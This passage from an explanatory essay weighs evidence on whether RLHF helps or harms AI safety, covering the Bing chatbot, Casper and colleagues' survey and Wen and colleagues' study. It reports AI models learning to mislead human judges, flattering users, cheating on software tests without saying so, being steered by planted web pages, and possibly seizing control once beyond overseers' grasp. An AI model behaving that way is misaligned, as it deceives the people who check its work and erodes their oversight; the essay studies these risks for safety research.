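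Two of OpenAI's models offered a more direct comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT, using RL on a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI warned that it might have trained such models on different data. Both models also learned from human ratings, so comparing them gives evidence about the value of the RL step but can't show what OpenAI would have built without human feedback.

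### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users soon published conversations in which the chatbot, which they called Sydney, was hostile to them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka saw this as a natural experiment. If the guess was right, Microsoft had spent a few months using the next best method after RLHF and had produced something he considered economically unviable, while ChatGPT had survived much longer exposure to people trying to misuse it.

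Another commenter agreed that Microsoft had trained the Bing chatbot badly, but thought that supervised fine-tuning on highly rated data could do much better. The Bing chatbot repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA chatbot, both trained without RL, did not. Habryka was sceptical and suggested a bet. He expected that if Microsoft used only more supervised training to fix the Bing chatbot, it would keep failing much more seriously than ChatGPT.

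Unlike ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot also read web pages while it answered, and some users published pages to steer it. Branwen also argued that two models may score almost the same on ordinary questions and still behave very differently when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. This helps Habryka's case, because a modest gap between text-davinci-002 and its successor on ordinary tasks could then have mattered a lot to a company worried about its reputation.

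The Bing episode is good evidence that a strong language model with poor fine-tuning can make a bad product, but weak evidence about RLHF. The claim about how Microsoft trained the model was an outsider's guess, and Bing's chatbot differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

Christiano conceded that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with models the size of GPT-3, and began to work only later. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and studied approaches suited to smaller models in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. It removes much of what he had hoped to gain by starting early, but it doesn't show that the work did harm.

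### What better practice could fix

Critics argue that RLHF hides faults because it discourages what raters mark down. Faults that raters can see become rarer, while those they can't see remain, or spread if they make answers more attractive. Developers may then think their model is safer than it is and have less reason to look for a deeper remedy.

Casper and Davies led a group of 32 researchers, including David Krueger, who had worked on DeepMind's 2018 proposal for reward modelling. They divided the known problems with RLHF into those that developers could reasonably address by improving RLHF and those they called fundamental, which would require a method that was no longer RLHF. They classed ten of the 23 problems as fundamental, and the table lists the main ones.

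| Where the problem arises | Better practice could address it | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Unrepresentative or malicious raters; careless mistakes; raters who lack information | Work too difficult for people to judge; raters whom a model can mislead |
| Reward model | Costly and indirect ways of testing it | One reward for people who disagree; wrong lessons from correct labels; reward hacking |
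| Policy | Answers that become less varied; users who trick the model into breaking its rules | A wrong goal learned from correct rewards; an incentive to seek power |

Casper and colleagues classify the simulated hand of 2017 as a problem that better practice can address, because its evaluators only lacked information. But even people with all the information may judge badly. In one study they cite, raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people overlooked security holes in code written with an AI assistant's help.

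Comparisons can also lose information that raters have. In an example from the survey, an action of type A is always worth 1 to the rater. An action of type B is worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise thinks it worthless. The rater's estimates of B therefore average 4, but the rater prefers A in 60 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher.

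The same arithmetic can lead raters to prefer a dangerous system. Suppose one assistant always gives answers worth 1, while another gives answers worth 2 nine times out of ten and does damage worth −100 the tenth time. A rater who judges every answer correctly prefers the second assistant in 90 per cent of comparisons, although its average value is about −8.

Some of the survey's evidence closely fits the charge. RLHF seems to improve a model's average behaviour, but Casper and colleagues found its effect on the worst cases unclear. Users could still talk RLHF-trained chatbots into giving answers that their developers had tried to prevent. Training had evidently made these answers unlikely in ordinary conversation without removing the ability to give them. Developers may also overlook remaining problems, because they usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people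 whether they like the results. This test relies on the same kind of judgement as the training, so the two tend to fail in the same cases.

The survey is weaker evidence that RLHF makes matters worse. For example, models flatter people even before RLHF. Casper and colleagues wrote that RLHF had not solved this and had amplified it in some cases, but that it was unclear how much RLHF causes it. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is a clearer case because the company blamed a new reward signal. Many of the other problems the survey lists affect machine learning in general.

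How much it matters that RLHF's limitations are called "fundamental" depends on what counts as RLHF. Christiano had always expected the simple version to run into trouble, and wanted AI to help the raters. Casper and colleagues listed such help among the ways to improve RLHF, but did not think it could be a complete solution, because someone must first make sure that the AI assistant is aligned. The two sides therefore agreed about the basic method but disagreed about its extensions. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways, though they admitted that such safeguards might be hard to find.

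### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues directly tested the charge that training a model on human approval makes it better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. They used questions about written passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. Both have known correct answers, so the researchers could check how accurately people judged the model's answers before and after RLHF. The study took 150 hours of human evaluation.

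After RLHF, people became worse at judging the model's work. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24 per cent on the questions and 18 per cent on the programming problems. Wen and colleagues had not set out to train a deceptive model, and they used widely accepted rewards, whereas an earlier experiment had used fragile rewards designed to be hacked.

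This study is the most direct support for the charge, because it measures the gap between looking right and being right and shows that RLHF widens it. It covers two tasks and one group of judges, so the size of the effect may differ for professional raters or other models. Developers can now often use a program to check answers to these kinds of tasks. The concern is greater for work that has no answer key, because nobody can measure the gap there.

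Christiano's reply to the charge, written the year before, also applies to the experiment. He accepted that some bad behaviour looks fine. But researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one under a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. Wen and colleagues did roughly the second, using known answers for the check. Christiano argued that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He thought that without RLHF, developers still would not have looked for a deep solution and would have covered the same faults with many other quick fixes.

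The problem does not seem to require human raters, since the OpenAI model that learned to cheat on software tests without mentioning it got its reward from a program. Training against any imperfect check, including the human raters in RLHF, can favour behaviour that the check misses.

A more worrying version of the charge is that RLHF might work at first and fail only once systems are more capable than the people judging them. Christiano himself had described this possibility in December 2022. He said that people could use RLHF to train a system not to seize control, and would succeed for as long as they could follow what it was doing. He still expected that researchers could create small versions of such failures in the laboratory and learn from them. The researcher he was debating doubted that laboratory examples would persuade anyone, and expected a real system to behave well until it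 was strong enough to seize control. Christiano thought it was an open empirical question whether systems would become deceptive in this way despite simple countermeasures. He thought the arguments made it plausible but could not justify putting the chance at 90 per cent instead of 50.

Some critics preferred to drop RL and steer a model that only predicts text. Such a model stays close to what people actually write, whereas RL pushes it towards whatever scores highest, including strategies no person would use. Christiano replied that most of the changes they complained about came from supervised fine-tuning, and he did not see why predicting good human answers instead of web pages would make a model less safe. He suspected that equally useful models differed little in how dangerous they were, and said the question needed experiments.

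### Pleasing users and controlling powerful systems

In 2022 OpenAI called InstructGPT more aligned than GPT-3 because it did more of what customers wanted. Safety researchers had been using "alignment" to mean the problem of controlling a system more capable than the people in charge of it. A company can collect more ratings and get a model to do more of what customers want without getting any nearer to solving that problem. One critic argued that, for anyone who judges a method by its effect on society, the examples so far showed only that RLHF makes AI more valuable, which leads companies to build more of it before they know how to control it.

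Christiano agreed with part of this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he asked readers to reject any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He wanted to see narrower work, including training systems to answer correctly where people can't easily check them, and preventing failures too rare or too dangerous to train on. He was also interested in cases where a model appears to have information that it doesn't give its users. Another researcher drew a sharper distinction, saying that a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would contribute only to capabilities.

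Casper and colleagues made a related distinction between RLHF as a way to study alignment and RLHF as an engineering tool for products, and called for research on how the two are connected. They proposed that companies disclose how they choose raters, what kind of feedback they collect and how they test the reward model, so that outsiders could judge a product's safety by more than its popularity.

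Even the more modest aim of doing what people want requires deciding which people. Like Ouyang and colleagues, Casper and colleagues thought that no single system could suit groups whose views conflict. They compared this problem with democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be more acceptable to people than the alternatives. OpenAI's 40 contractors could not claim to represent people in the way a democratic government can.

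The defenders' best reply concerns how hard the problem looked before 2017. One commenter recalled that a decade before ChatGPT, people who worried about AI risk could not see how anyone would write human values into a reward function. By 2023 they took it for granted that companies would train advanced systems with something like RLHF. Christiano similarly argued that much of the earlier alignment research would be necessary only if learning from people took an impractical amount of feedback. The 2017 experiments and the language models that followed showed that many tasks did not require that much.

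Sceptics answered that rewarding a machine for pleasing a person was an old idea with an obvious flaw, because the machine gains just as much by deceiving the person. TAMER and the other early systems confirm that the idea was old, but they could not show that it would work on large problems.

RLHF therefore solved a problem that safety researchers had considered very hard, how to give a machine a goal that people can recognise but can't write down. It left open what to do when people can't reliably recognise whether a goal has been met, and Wen and colleagues' judges were already failing to do so on reading questions and short programs.
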